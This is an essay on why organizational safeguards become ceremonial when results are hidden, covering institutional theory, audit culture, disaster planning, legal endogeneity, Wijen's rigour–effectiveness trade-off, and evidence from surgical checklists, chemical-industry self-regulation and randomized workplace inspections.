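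Ouchi speculates that when performance is unclear and interests also conflict, control becomes "purely ceremonial and symbolic", as the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had found in schools. Unlike ceremony in the laboratory, which keeps committed people committed, this kind no longer controls anyone.

A safety department can stop taking danger seriously without changing its routine, and the interests of people outside the department matter too. Inspectors may be loyal to one another and to a company that badly wants the plant to keep running, while the people who live nearby would rather it shut down for repairs. These inspectors would meet Ouchi's conditions for a clan and still neglect the neighbors. Their drills and signed forms would look the same as those of inspectors who took the danger seriously, and a regulator who visits for a few days has little else to go by.

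## Why do procedures and audits multiply when results are hidden?

Lenders, insurers, customers and courts, like regulators, judge an organization by its routines, and it needs their approval to get loans, contracts and permits. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) used this dependence to explain why organizations have so many departments, programs and rules, including some that seem to do little for the work.

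### Looking rational

Meyer and Rowan's first premise is that people share beliefs about what a properly run organization should have, such as a personnel department in a large company or someone in charge of safety in a factory. They call these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether a given department or rule achieves anything, not because the beliefs are false.

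The second premise is that an organization gains legitimacy by adopting such structures. Outsiders accept it as proper and question its conduct less, which brings it money and makes it more likely to survive. Economic forecasts can help a company win over investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if its plans fail, the managers can use the forecasts to show that they decided prudently. Meyer and Rowan observe that building owners similarly need No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, to avoid charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, closure by the state.

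Legitimacy matters most where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car and sue if it is bad, but it is much harder to do this with a high school graduate. A school therefore depends heavily on having teachers with the right credentials and pupils who have taken the right courses. People can judge a nuclear plant's electricity directly, but they have to judge its safety more by things like credentials, as they do with a school.

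The structures that bring an organization legitimacy often get in the way of its work. Because rules are general, they may not fit particular cases. An official curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Rules from different sources may also contradict each other. Managers could refuse to adopt the rules, but then they would have to document that their own way works better. They could admit that the rules don't fit the work, but then they would lose the legitimacy they adopted the rules to get. Promising reform has a similar drawback, because it means admitting that the present arrangements are faulty.

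### The logic of confidence

Meyer and Rowan concluded in 1977 that organizations keep their formal structure but let the actual work depart from it, as the tea plantations did. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't watch them closely. They describe goals as activities, so a hospital's stated goal is to treat patients rather than cure them. They also avoid collecting figures on results. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals tried to ignore cure rates and that schools played down measures of achievement.

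On Meyer and Rowan's account, results are sometimes hidden because organizations would rather not see them. They argue that American schools once gave fairly specific training, which people judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later moved to vaguer services, which people judged by certificates. This can't explain every hidden result, but organizations can leave some results unmeasured. A plant, for example, can choose whether to record how often its backup pump fails to start.

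Organizations like this still function because people inside and outside them assume that everyone is doing their job. Meyer and Rowan call this the "logic of confidence and good faith". A principal doesn't check what a teacher does in class, an accrediting agency accepts the teacher's credentials, and people who notice something odd tactfully overlook it. An inspection would break this assumption and might uncover something embarrassing, so Meyer and Rowan expect such organizations to keep inspections few and ceremonial.

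Meyer and Rowan do not regard this confidence as fraud. Committed staff often work around unsuitable rules to get good results, and Meyer and Rowan leave open whether such organizations serve society better in the long run. Tactfully overlooking problems is more dangerous in a nuclear plant, where the problem could be a leaking valve.

The paper sets out a theory and suggests ways to test it, such as checking whether banks lend more to companies whose plans come with economic projections, but it reports no such tests.

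### When organizations do what they promised

Meyer and Rowan also expected outsiders to avoid inspecting, and this part of their theory has held up worst. Auditing has grown dramatically since the 1980s, particularly in the United Kingdom and North America. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) reports the usual explanation, that the public came to trust organizations less and so demanded proof that they did what they said.

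In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that such pressure pushes organizations to carry out policies they might once have kept on paper, so any gap is more likely to open between means and ends. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) ask whether this should still be called "decoupling". Bromley and Powell expect three consequences when organizations try to monitor activities whose link to the organization's goals is unclear.

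The first is a more complex internal structure. Suppose a regulator asks a plant to show that its staff take danger seriously. The plant appoints a coordinator, who needs a yearly survey, an analyst to interpret it and a committee to respond. These people have real work to do, whereas Meyer and Rowan's safety department might have existed mainly on the organization chart.

The plant also never finishes reforming, because its survey scores are as ambiguous as its near-miss reports. Higher scores may only mean that staff have learned which answers managers like. Since the scores can't show whether the program works, every new manager can make a case for replacing it.

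Monitoring takes resources away from the organization's core goals. Inspectors who spend hours on surveys and committees have less time for their rounds of the plant. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of paperwork crowding out vigilance, except that the plant orders the paperwork instead of offering a bonus for it.

The first consequence is the easiest to check because anyone can count a plant's committees. Establishing the third would require knowing what the inspectors would otherwise have done with their time.

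### Counting toilets

Ramoglou and colleagues followed an aid organization, given the pseudonym TDO, for several years and saw its work change in the way Bromley and Powell describe. TDO had a head office in the UK and ran projects on energy, food, water and poverty in South-East Asia. Donor countries grew more concerned about how aid organizations managed their money, so head office introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people its work had reached.

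The Asian office reorganized its work around the number of beneficiaries. It had been good at small pilot projects designed for particular places, but a report by outside consultants found that it now repeated existing projects to gain a few thousand more beneficiaries. It avoided advocacy, such as campaigning for policy changes, because the beneficiaries are harder to count and the effects usually come too late for the current plan. In health, it counted toilets. Their number rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director for Asia told the researchers, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure".

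The UK director, who had introduced the count, said he only wanted to give supporters a sense of the organization's scale, and he was frustrated that some staff had come to see the count as the most important thing. Ramoglou and colleagues conclude that he never expected it to steer the work and that the Asian office misread him. They point out that "we must do well on this metric" can come from a manager who believes in the metric, one who doesn't care what staff do about it, one who doubts it but wants staff to follow it anyway, or one who doubts it and expects staff to report it and otherwise carry on as before.

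On this reading, a gap between policy and practice would have protected the organization's real work. Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that leaders explain to staff what they expect and why. That may be hard, since a director who wrote down that a published figure was mostly for show would have trouble explaining the note to donors.

This case covers only one organization, and its director described his intentions after the count had gone wrong, when he had a reason to distance himself from it. The missing health gains are also weak evidence, since the benefits of better sanitation may take years to appear and a careful survey to detect. The change in which projects the office chose is better documented, and it is enough to show that an organization can end up choosing its work to suit a number meant for outsiders.

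### Making work auditable

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power attributes the growth of procedures to the needs of auditing. Auditors can only check what leaves a trace, so organizations create records and control systems for them to examine, and the work changes to suit the records. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, by contrast, formal structure shields the work from inspection.

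Suppose an experienced technician can tell from the sound of a pump that a bearing is wearing out. An auditor cannot check what she heard, so the plant asks her to record vibration readings at fixed points instead. The readings may be an improvement, because other people can compare them over time, but they may also lead her to stop listening to the pump.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that auditing keeps spreading despite widespread criticism because of the audit trail, the process of recording that links an activity to the report an auditor reads. People who produce such records daily come to treat them as facts about performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. They then keep more records than required and carry the habit into new areas. There is no obvious limit to what organizations report on. Universities in the UK,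 for example, already reported on their teaching and research when they had to start reporting on the effects of their research outside academia.

Power does not think auditing always damages what it measures. Health economists promoted the idea of a cost for each patient's care, but hospitals could not act on it until accountants calculated that cost. Similarly, staff at a plant that starts recording near misses may begin to discuss them.

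The phrase "audit society" became famous well outside accounting, as even Maltby acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power returns to three criticisms of his book *The Audit Society*: that it concentrated on the UK, that it lacked a mechanism (which the work on audit trails tries to supply), and that it "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning it chose cases in which the effect had already appeared. The last is the most serious, because a researcher who studies only organizations that audits have transformed cannot tell how often audits leave the work unchanged.

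### Plans for disasters nobody can manage

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke gives the name "fantasy documents" to plans for disasters so rare or so large that nobody has the experience to know what would work. The book's cases include plans to protect civilians in a nuclear war, clean up a huge oil spill and evacuate the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island.

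Planners make such a disaster look manageable by likening it to something familiar. For instance, they might use peacetime traffic to estimate how fast people could flee a nuclear attack. The plans mainly serve to persuade other people that the experts have the danger under control, though Clarke does not accuse the planners of lying, and some may believe in their plans.

Plans do not always persuade outsiders. The county around the Shoreham nuclear plant decided that no evacuation plan could work and refused to take part in one. The utility wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but the plant never entered commercial service.

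When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had a plan for large spills in those waters, yet crews recovered only a small part of the oil. The plan was a fantasy in Clarke's sense if its writers had no grounds, such as a drill or an earlier spill of a similar size, for expecting it to work. Its failure alone does not show that. Writing a plan can also be useful in itself, for example if it makes someone notice that the only road out of town is too narrow for an evacuation.

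### What courts accept as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced how procedures can come to count as obedience to the law. American laws against discrimination at work set a broad goal without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which people came to see as normal as they spread. Lawyers then pointed to these measures in court, and judges began to treat having them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the law's content comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

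Edelman and colleagues tested the idea on a large sample of federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from the 1960s to the 1990s. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, and were more likely to defer when the case depended on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Part of the trend may have occurred because employers' procedures improved and so deserved more weight.

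In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could avoid liability in some sexual harassment cases if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. A judge can find that a procedure that exists only on paper does not meet the "reasonable care" standard, so how much protection employees get depends on how closely judges examine these procedures.

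### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Organizations copy a structure once people consider it normal, even if nobody checks what it does |
| Auditability (Power) | Work shifts toward whatever leaves a record, even if the law and public opinion stay the same |
| Fantasy documents (Clarke) | Organizations write confident plans even where they have no relevant experience |
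| Legal endogeneity (Edelman) | The legal standard itself moves toward what companies have already built |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same plant. It may have a safety department because every plant has one, inspection forms laid out to suit the auditors, and an evacuation plan based on a comparison with a hurricane. If the regulator stopped auditing, Meyer and Rowan would expect the department to survive for as long as people thought a plant ought to have one. Power's later work suggests that the forms might survive too, because staff would have come to rely on them.

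Procedures can also multiply for simpler reasons, such as size, since large and complicated organizations need more coordination. Meyer and Rowan accept this and claim only that organizations would become more elaborate even if the complexity of their dealings stayed the same.

Liability is another possible explanation. Companies surely write procedures because lawsuits are expensive, and the No Smoking signs are an example. If judges and insurers could tell which procedures work, fear of lawsuits would push companies toward those. Where they can't tell, a company protects itself with whatever they accept as a sign of care. Edelman's theory explains how they come to accept it, so liability is part of that theory rather than an alternative to it.

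A more serious alternative explanation is that procedures multiply as people learn from failures. Engineers who have seen a backup pump fail may add a weekly test because they understand what went wrong, and a thick rulebook may be a record of such lessons. If so, most procedures should address a known type of failure, and people should drop those that prove useless. Meyer and Rowan would instead expect a plant to adopt procedures when they become normal elsewhere, whatever its own experience.

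When results are hidden, it is hard to tell which procedures are useless. Managers have little reason to find out, because a manager who abolishes a form will have to explain that decision if an accident follows, while nobody notices the hours spent filling it in. Useless procedures can therefore pile up next to useful ones, even if each began as an honest lesson. A regulator could start to separate them by asking, for each form, which past failure it would have caught and what staff have ever done differently because of it.

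## Does stricter enforcement help achieve the goal?

Wijen argues that in opaque fields, more inspections, more detailed rules and heavier penalties make companies follow the rules, but can also make the rules worse at achieving their purpose. People often call for such measures when they learn that a safeguard has become a ritual, for example if tea plantations enforce the rules on safety gear only while the certifier is there.

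### Why opacity calls for strict rules

A farmer may break a rule because he never noticed the problem, doesn't know how to fix it, or sees no reason to spend money on something nobody will check. Wijen matches a remedy to each reason. Explicit rules help the farmer notice what matters. He can act on a list that rules out forced labor and requires safe working conditions more easily than on a phrase like "promoting social equity." Technical advice gives him the know-how, as when the coffee label UTZ Certified advised farmers on raising their yields and quality. A higher price or access to better buyers gives him a motive.

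But a valuable label also attracts companies that want it without meeting the standard. The standard therefore needs independent audits and a credible threat of withdrawing the label. Auditors need farms to use uniform practices, because they can check one method much more easily than a hundred local ones.

Wijen's first proposition is that companies in more opaque fields are less likely to comply in earnest unless a standard has concrete and uniform rules, strong incentives and active teaching of "best practices".

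### How strict rules can miss the goal

The second proposition is that the more opaque a field is, the less likely a strict standard of this kind is to achieve its goals, even if companies follow it. Wijen gives three reasons.

Solving one problem may create another when many causes interact. The main example is the ban on child labor, which may suit families with middling incomes but keep poorer children out of school. Fairtrade required small cocoa farmers to join cooperatives to increase their bargaining power. According to the Forum of African Investigative Reporters, whose 2012 investigation Wijen quotes, this worsened exploitation by the traditional cocoa bosses.

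Uniform rules also don't account for differences between places or changes over time. A fixed catch quota may stop making sense when the fish migrate. A Cameroonian farmer told reporters that he saw children's farm work as household chores, not abuse.

Lastly, strict rules stop people from using solutions better than the ones the rule-makers thought of. A grower who finds a way to control pests with less spraying may lose his label if the standard prescribes a different method.

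Together, the two propositions imply that strict rules reduce cheating but serve the goal less well, while flexible rules could serve the goal better but make it easier to pretend to comply. Bromley and Powell argued that a policy may have little connection with its goal. Wijen adds that enforcing the policy can weaken that connection further.

The evidence for this is thin. Both Fairtrade examples come from one critical investigation, in which farmers described a risk to their children's schooling that nobody had measured. Wijen also treats detailed rules and tough policing as a package, although a certifier could double its unannounced visits to tea plantations without adding a rule. Protective clothing for pesticide sprayers has few side effects and makes sense on nearly every plantation, so Wijen's three reasons barely apply to it.

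### Three ways to soften the trade-off

Wijen's third proposition is that three remedies make the trade-off less severe. The first is to design rules with their side effects in mind. Before adopting a ban on child labor, for example, rule-makers would map whom it affects, directly and indirectly, and run simulations or write scenarios. They might find that in a very poor region it works better to limit children's hours and tasks and make the employer provide schooling. This helps with side effects that somebody can foresee. But a simulation is reliable only if its makers understand the causes, and people in an opaque field lack that understanding.

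The second remedy is to get companies to adopt the goal as their own. Wijen suggests regular training, farmers' clubs and screening applicants for commitment. Companies that care about the goal need fewer rules, and the standard-setter can trust them to experiment. This is close to Ouchi's clan and has the same weakness, since it depends on finding people who are willing to be persuaded. Wijen himself calls it naïve to expect purely selfish companies to become believers.

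The third is to combine a few core principles for everyone, such as worker safety, with "niche" standards for different conditions. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, mostly worked with large fisheries that kept good data, and Wijen suggests a separate standard for small fisheries in developing countries that have little data. Starbucks and the environmental group Conservation International based their coffee standard on field experiments in the countries where the farmers worked. The drawback of niche standards is that companies are tempted to claim they belong in the niche with the easiest standard. Standard-setters use uniform rules partly to prevent this.

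Wijen concludes that even with all three remedies, no standard in a highly opaque field can fully achieve its goals.

### Does the idea mix incompatible theories?

In their commentary, Haack and Schoeneborn first object to the term "means–ends decoupling". A company that adopts a policy only on paper is protecting its legitimacy, which was Meyer and Rowan's subject, whereas a company that carries out a policy that doesn't work has a technical problem with costs, design or effectiveness. Haack and Schoeneborn argue that the two ideas come from incompatible theories. Social constructionists hold that people work out their goals together and revise them as they discover what they can do, so practices have no fixed goal to drift away from. Functionalists treat goals as facts against which a researcher can measure performance.

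Wijen replied in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra* (2015) that the gap between means and ends was in the theory from the start, since Meyer and Rowan had described formal structures as myths about the rational way to reach desirable ends. He also sees no proof that the theories are incompatible, and finds it outrageous to suggest that scholars should study empty adoption but not look for solutions.

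Wijen's argument is stronger where safeguards are concerned. Whether tighter rules harm the goal is a question of fact, whatever scholars call the gap. The constructionist point has some force for a goal like "sustainability", which people define as they go along. It has much less force for avoiding a reactor accident, although people still have to negotiate how small a risk is small enough. But Haack and Schoeneborn are right that the two gaps need different remedies. Catching a plant that skips a test is different from replacing a test that finds nothing, and Wijen's trade-off only makes sense if we distinguish the two gaps.

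### Can empty promises become real?

Haack and Schoeneborn's second objection is that Wijen's account is static and overlooks that a company that adopts a policy for show may not keep pretending forever. They draw on *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), in which Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions on corporate social responsibility (CSR) can lead to improvement, because the company has publicly committed itself to something better.

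Suppose a bank announces that it will not finance dams that drive people from their homes, and campaigners find that it still does. The bank can then either admit that its promise was worthless or start to keep it. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) call this "moral entrapment" in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*. They studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the social and environmental risks of large projects they finance.

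András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes such a change in a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency formally adopted a new way of allocating its budget, but officials went on dividing the money much as before. Even for show, the agency needed people who could run the new system, so it hired staff who understood the method and believed in it. As they gained influence, practice moved toward the official policy. A single case shows that this is possible but not how often it happens, and new staff with different beliefs could presumably have moved practice the other way.

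Evidence on public promises is weaker. According to *Tweet this*, a summary by Emerald Publishing, Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US and found that public statements prompted action inside companies. One executive called them a "commitment device". Making such statements is part of these professionals' work, so one would expect them to view the practice favourably. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, describes how managers can leave employees disengaged by repeating promises that don't match practice. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen and colleagues themselves call the relationship between talk and action "precarious", because what follows a promise depends on how other people take it up.

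In *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, Haack and Schoeneborn built a mathematical model in which a company can ignore a practice, adopt it for show or adopt it for real. Each year it has some probability of moving from one state to another, and that probability depends on whether outsiders can see what the company does. They compared constant scrutiny, no scrutiny, scrutiny that fades and scrutiny that begins late.

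An example with invented numbers shows how delaying scrutiny could lead more companies to adopt a practice for real. Under scrutiny, 2% of the companies that ignore the practice adopt it for real each year, and none pretend. After ten years, 18 out of 100 companies have adopted it for real. Suppose instead that nobody checks for the first five years, and each year 30% of the companies still ignoring the practice start pretending to follow it, because pretending is easy. By the end of year five, 83 are pretending. Scrutiny then begins, and 10% of the pretenders adopt the practice for real each year. After ten years, 36 companies have adopted it for real, twice as many as under constant scrutiny.

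The result depends on the pretenders not dropping the practice. If half of them dropped it each year once scrutiny began, the final number would be only about 20. Haack and Schoeneborn find that late scrutiny works best if few companies go straight from ignoring a practice to adopting it for real, and if few real adopters abandon it under scrutiny. They think both conditions are common but say their results still need empirical validation. The published version, *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (2021), adds that abandoning the practice must be difficult, and that companies must be pretending out of hypocrisy rather than opportunism, which a regulator would find hard to check.

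In the rejoinder, Wijen agrees that symbolic adoption can become real over time, but doubts that the gap will close completely. In an opaque field, people can interpret the same rule in many ways, and companies may have interests that dialogue will not change. A factory that wants higher profits may go on avoiding expensive pollution controls however often it meets the people who wrote the standard.

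A gap between policy and practice can close without a crackdown, so a regulator who punishes every early failure may drive away companies that would have improved. This dynamic objection corrects the trade-off but doesn't refute it, because the model counts how many companies really adopt a practice and leaves open whether the practice works. The model also treats the years of pretending as acceptable. They may be for a recycling program, but with a safeguard against a reactor accident, people living near the plant would bear the risk in the meantime without knowing it.

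### Two kinds of opacity

Wijen originally treated opacity mostly as one thing. Wijen and Flowers (2023), in *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, distinguish two kinds. Systemic opacity comes from the problem itself, when its setting is complex, varied and changing. Behavioral opacity comes from people's difficulties in interpreting a problem and acting on it.

Wijen and Flowers expect rigid standards to work when a problem is transparent or when its opacity is only behavioral, and to do harm when the opacity is systemic. For problems with both kinds of opacity, they expect moderately rigid standards to work best. This is considerably narrower than the 2014 claim that strict rules threaten the goal in every opaque field.

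Wijen and Flowers illustrate the framework with two leading standards, one for fisheries and one for real estate. Both dealt effectively with transparent issues but had limited success with opaque ones. This fits the general worry about opacity but gives less support to the more useful prediction that strict rules still work where the only difficulty is people's behavior. Two standards are also too few to separate the effect of opacity from other differences between the issues.

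### When to tighten the rules

Enforcement spreads the effects of a rule, whether good or bad. Suppose a ban on child labor benefits the children on a farm by 1 point if the owners can afford to do without their work, and harms them by 2 points if the owners can't. If the owners of 80 out of 100 farms can afford it, the average benefit is 0.4 points per farm (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If only 60 can, the average harm is 0.2 points.

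A regulator who uses the ban's average effects to decide to enforce it strictly in the first region and not in the second could be making a mistake, because farms don't break rules at random. Suppose that in the first region the 80 farms that can afford the ban already obey it, and the 20 that can't are breaking it. If she forced those 20 to comply, their children would lose 40 points with no gain, even though the ban does good overall. If the 20 rule-breakers could easily afford the ban, making them comply would gain 20 points. She therefore needs to know who is breaking the rule and why.

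Stricter enforcement should help most when a rule suits nearly everyone and people break it to save money or effort. A clear example is a plant that skips the weekly test of its backup pump to save staff time. The test has few side effects, every plant with such a pump needs it, and a visiting inspector can ask to see the pump start.

Stricter enforcement is likely to hurt when the right action depends on circumstances the rule-maker can't foresee. If a regulator replaces an open-ended search for faults with a list of 200 items and fines the plant for every blank, inspectors will probably stop looking for other faults, much as the bonus for paperwork crowded out vigilance. The regulator could still enforce an open-ended search strictly by visiting unannounced, asking inspectors what they looked for and why, and following up on what they found, but this takes more skill than checking boxes.

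## What do measured comparisons show about procedures and results?

Researchers have tested whether procedures improve outcomes that can be measured, such as deaths after surgery, emissions of toxic chemicals and injuries at work. The reactor accidents that an inspection prevents can't be counted in this way.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anesthetic, staff check the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needle or sponge is missing.

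*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. The hospitals included ones in Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The share of patients for whom staff completed all six basic safety steps that the study tracked, such as giving antibiotics on time, rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

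The figures for individual hospitals do not fit well with the explanation that patients did better because more of them got the six steps.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
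| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Complications fell most at hospital 5, but the combined measure showed no improvement there because no patient got all six steps in either period. Staff almost never made the required check of the patient's airway. However, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

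Complications fell at Hospital 1 even though its staff already took the six steps for nearly every patient. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held them. Complications might also have fallen without the checklist, since the study had no comparison group of hospitals. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement remained after Haynes and colleagues adjusted for whether an observer was in the operating room, but staff with no observer in the room still knew about the study.

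From 2010, hospitals in Ontario, Canada, had to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before adoption with 106,000 in the three months after, at 101 hospitals. This was the largest sample among the 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%.

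The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, a worthwhile reduction, but 215,000 operations are too few to distinguish it from no change. The interval does rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

The two studies' results on deaths are closer than they seem. In the eight-hospital study, the death rate fell clearly only in the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from about 18 deaths to 11, which could easily be chance. Ontario's hospitals resemble the second group and had less room to improve. The results on complications are harder to reconcile, because the complication rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the rich countries' hospitals but hardly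 changed in Ontario.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of that gap. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader and the support of its management. Researchers showed the leaders where their hospital's care was weak, helped train staff and visited every site. The hospitals also adapted the checklist to their own routines. An Ontario hospital could meet its duty to report by having a nurse tick the boxes while the surgeon was busy. Nobody knows how often this happened, because the hospitals supplied their own compliance figures.

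Other studies are similarly mixed, and a review of 25 of them is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. In one American study from the review, with 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while the overall infection rate hardly changed. The fall may be real, because these infections were common enough to leave a lot of room for improvement, but it was the only clear change among seven types of surgery. In a randomized trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015), five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

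### Environmental standards and who checks them

In 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a program run by the chemical industry's trade association. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no level of pollution that a company had to reach. A company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled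 a member for falling short.

King and Lenox saw two ways such a program could fail. Heavy polluters might join to look like everyone else, and members might adopt the codes only on paper to save effort. Either way, the program would act as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. Some scholars expected the program to work without penalties, because lagging companies would be embarrassed in front of their peers and learn from the leaders at the association's many meetings.

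The results, which King later summarized in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, supported the pessimists. Members had worse environmental records than nonmembers and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly. The worse records may only mean that heavy polluters joined. The slower cuts are stronger evidence against the program, though they too could reflect which companies joined. Either way, a town would, on average, have been wrong to take comfort from its local plant's membership.

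According to King, the industry responded by changing the program's leaders and adding outside verification and a system to discipline and help companies that fell short. Members then became more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. King credits his own research with part of the reform, so he has a stake in whether it worked. He says only that the evidence "seems to suggest" a positive effect.

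Outside auditing does not guarantee better results. ISO 14001 requires a company to run an environmental management system, which an independent body certifies. Certified facilities as a group had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that carried out the standard thoroughly did better than comparable uncertified facilities, and they may have been better run to begin with, so the standard may not have caused the difference. A buyer who saw only the certificate could not tell which facilities had carried out the standard thoroughly.

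### Workplace inspections by lottery

The best evidence that a procedure can work comes from workplace safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after a bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. A simple comparison could therefore make inspections look harmful or helpful even if they had no effect.

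Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected.

The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, since an inspection gives a company no new reason to report those differently. American employers also keep injury logs, but inspectors often find gaps in them and order fuller records, so recorded injuries can rise even if the workplace has become safer. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) gave the example of very large factories in the late 1980s, whose reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few of them millions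 of dollars for poor record-keeping.

Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than they would have had without the inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. Levine and his co-authors looked for harm to the businesses and found none. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effects on employment and payroll were close to zero or slightly positive. The estimated effect on sales is imprecise, compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

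The agency picked workplaces to inspect by lottery, but the researchers didn't have the full list it had drawn from, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate" because the comparison group might include companies that the lottery had picked but inspectors had decided not to visit. The department also noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

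The same researchers then studied a federal program that chose workplaces for inspection by a true lottery, and they knew which workplaces were and weren't chosen. It covered 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80% of those chosen, so the estimated effect of an actual inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

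The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the gap may come from the comparison group, 24% of which also had an inspection within the next three years. Dividing the lower estimate of 3% by the 56-point difference in inspection rates between the groups roughly corrects for this and gives about 5%. The remaining difference must come from other choices, such as the longer period. The true effect is probably between the two published figures, and I would give more weight to the lower one because the researchers committed to that analysis beforehand.

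Even the lower figure is a good return. Inspections cost the agency about $3,400 each, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on fixing hazards.

These inspections were not a ritual, even though an official arrived, checked items against a rulebook and left. Levine also infers that most of the rules were not expensive and useless. If they had been, enforcing them would have hurt companies without preventing many injuries, and the opposite happened. This is evidence against a broad version of Wijen's trade-off, in which stricter enforcement weakens a rule's connection to its goal. It fits the later, narrower version, since the causes of many workplace injuries, such as an unguarded saw, are easy to identify.

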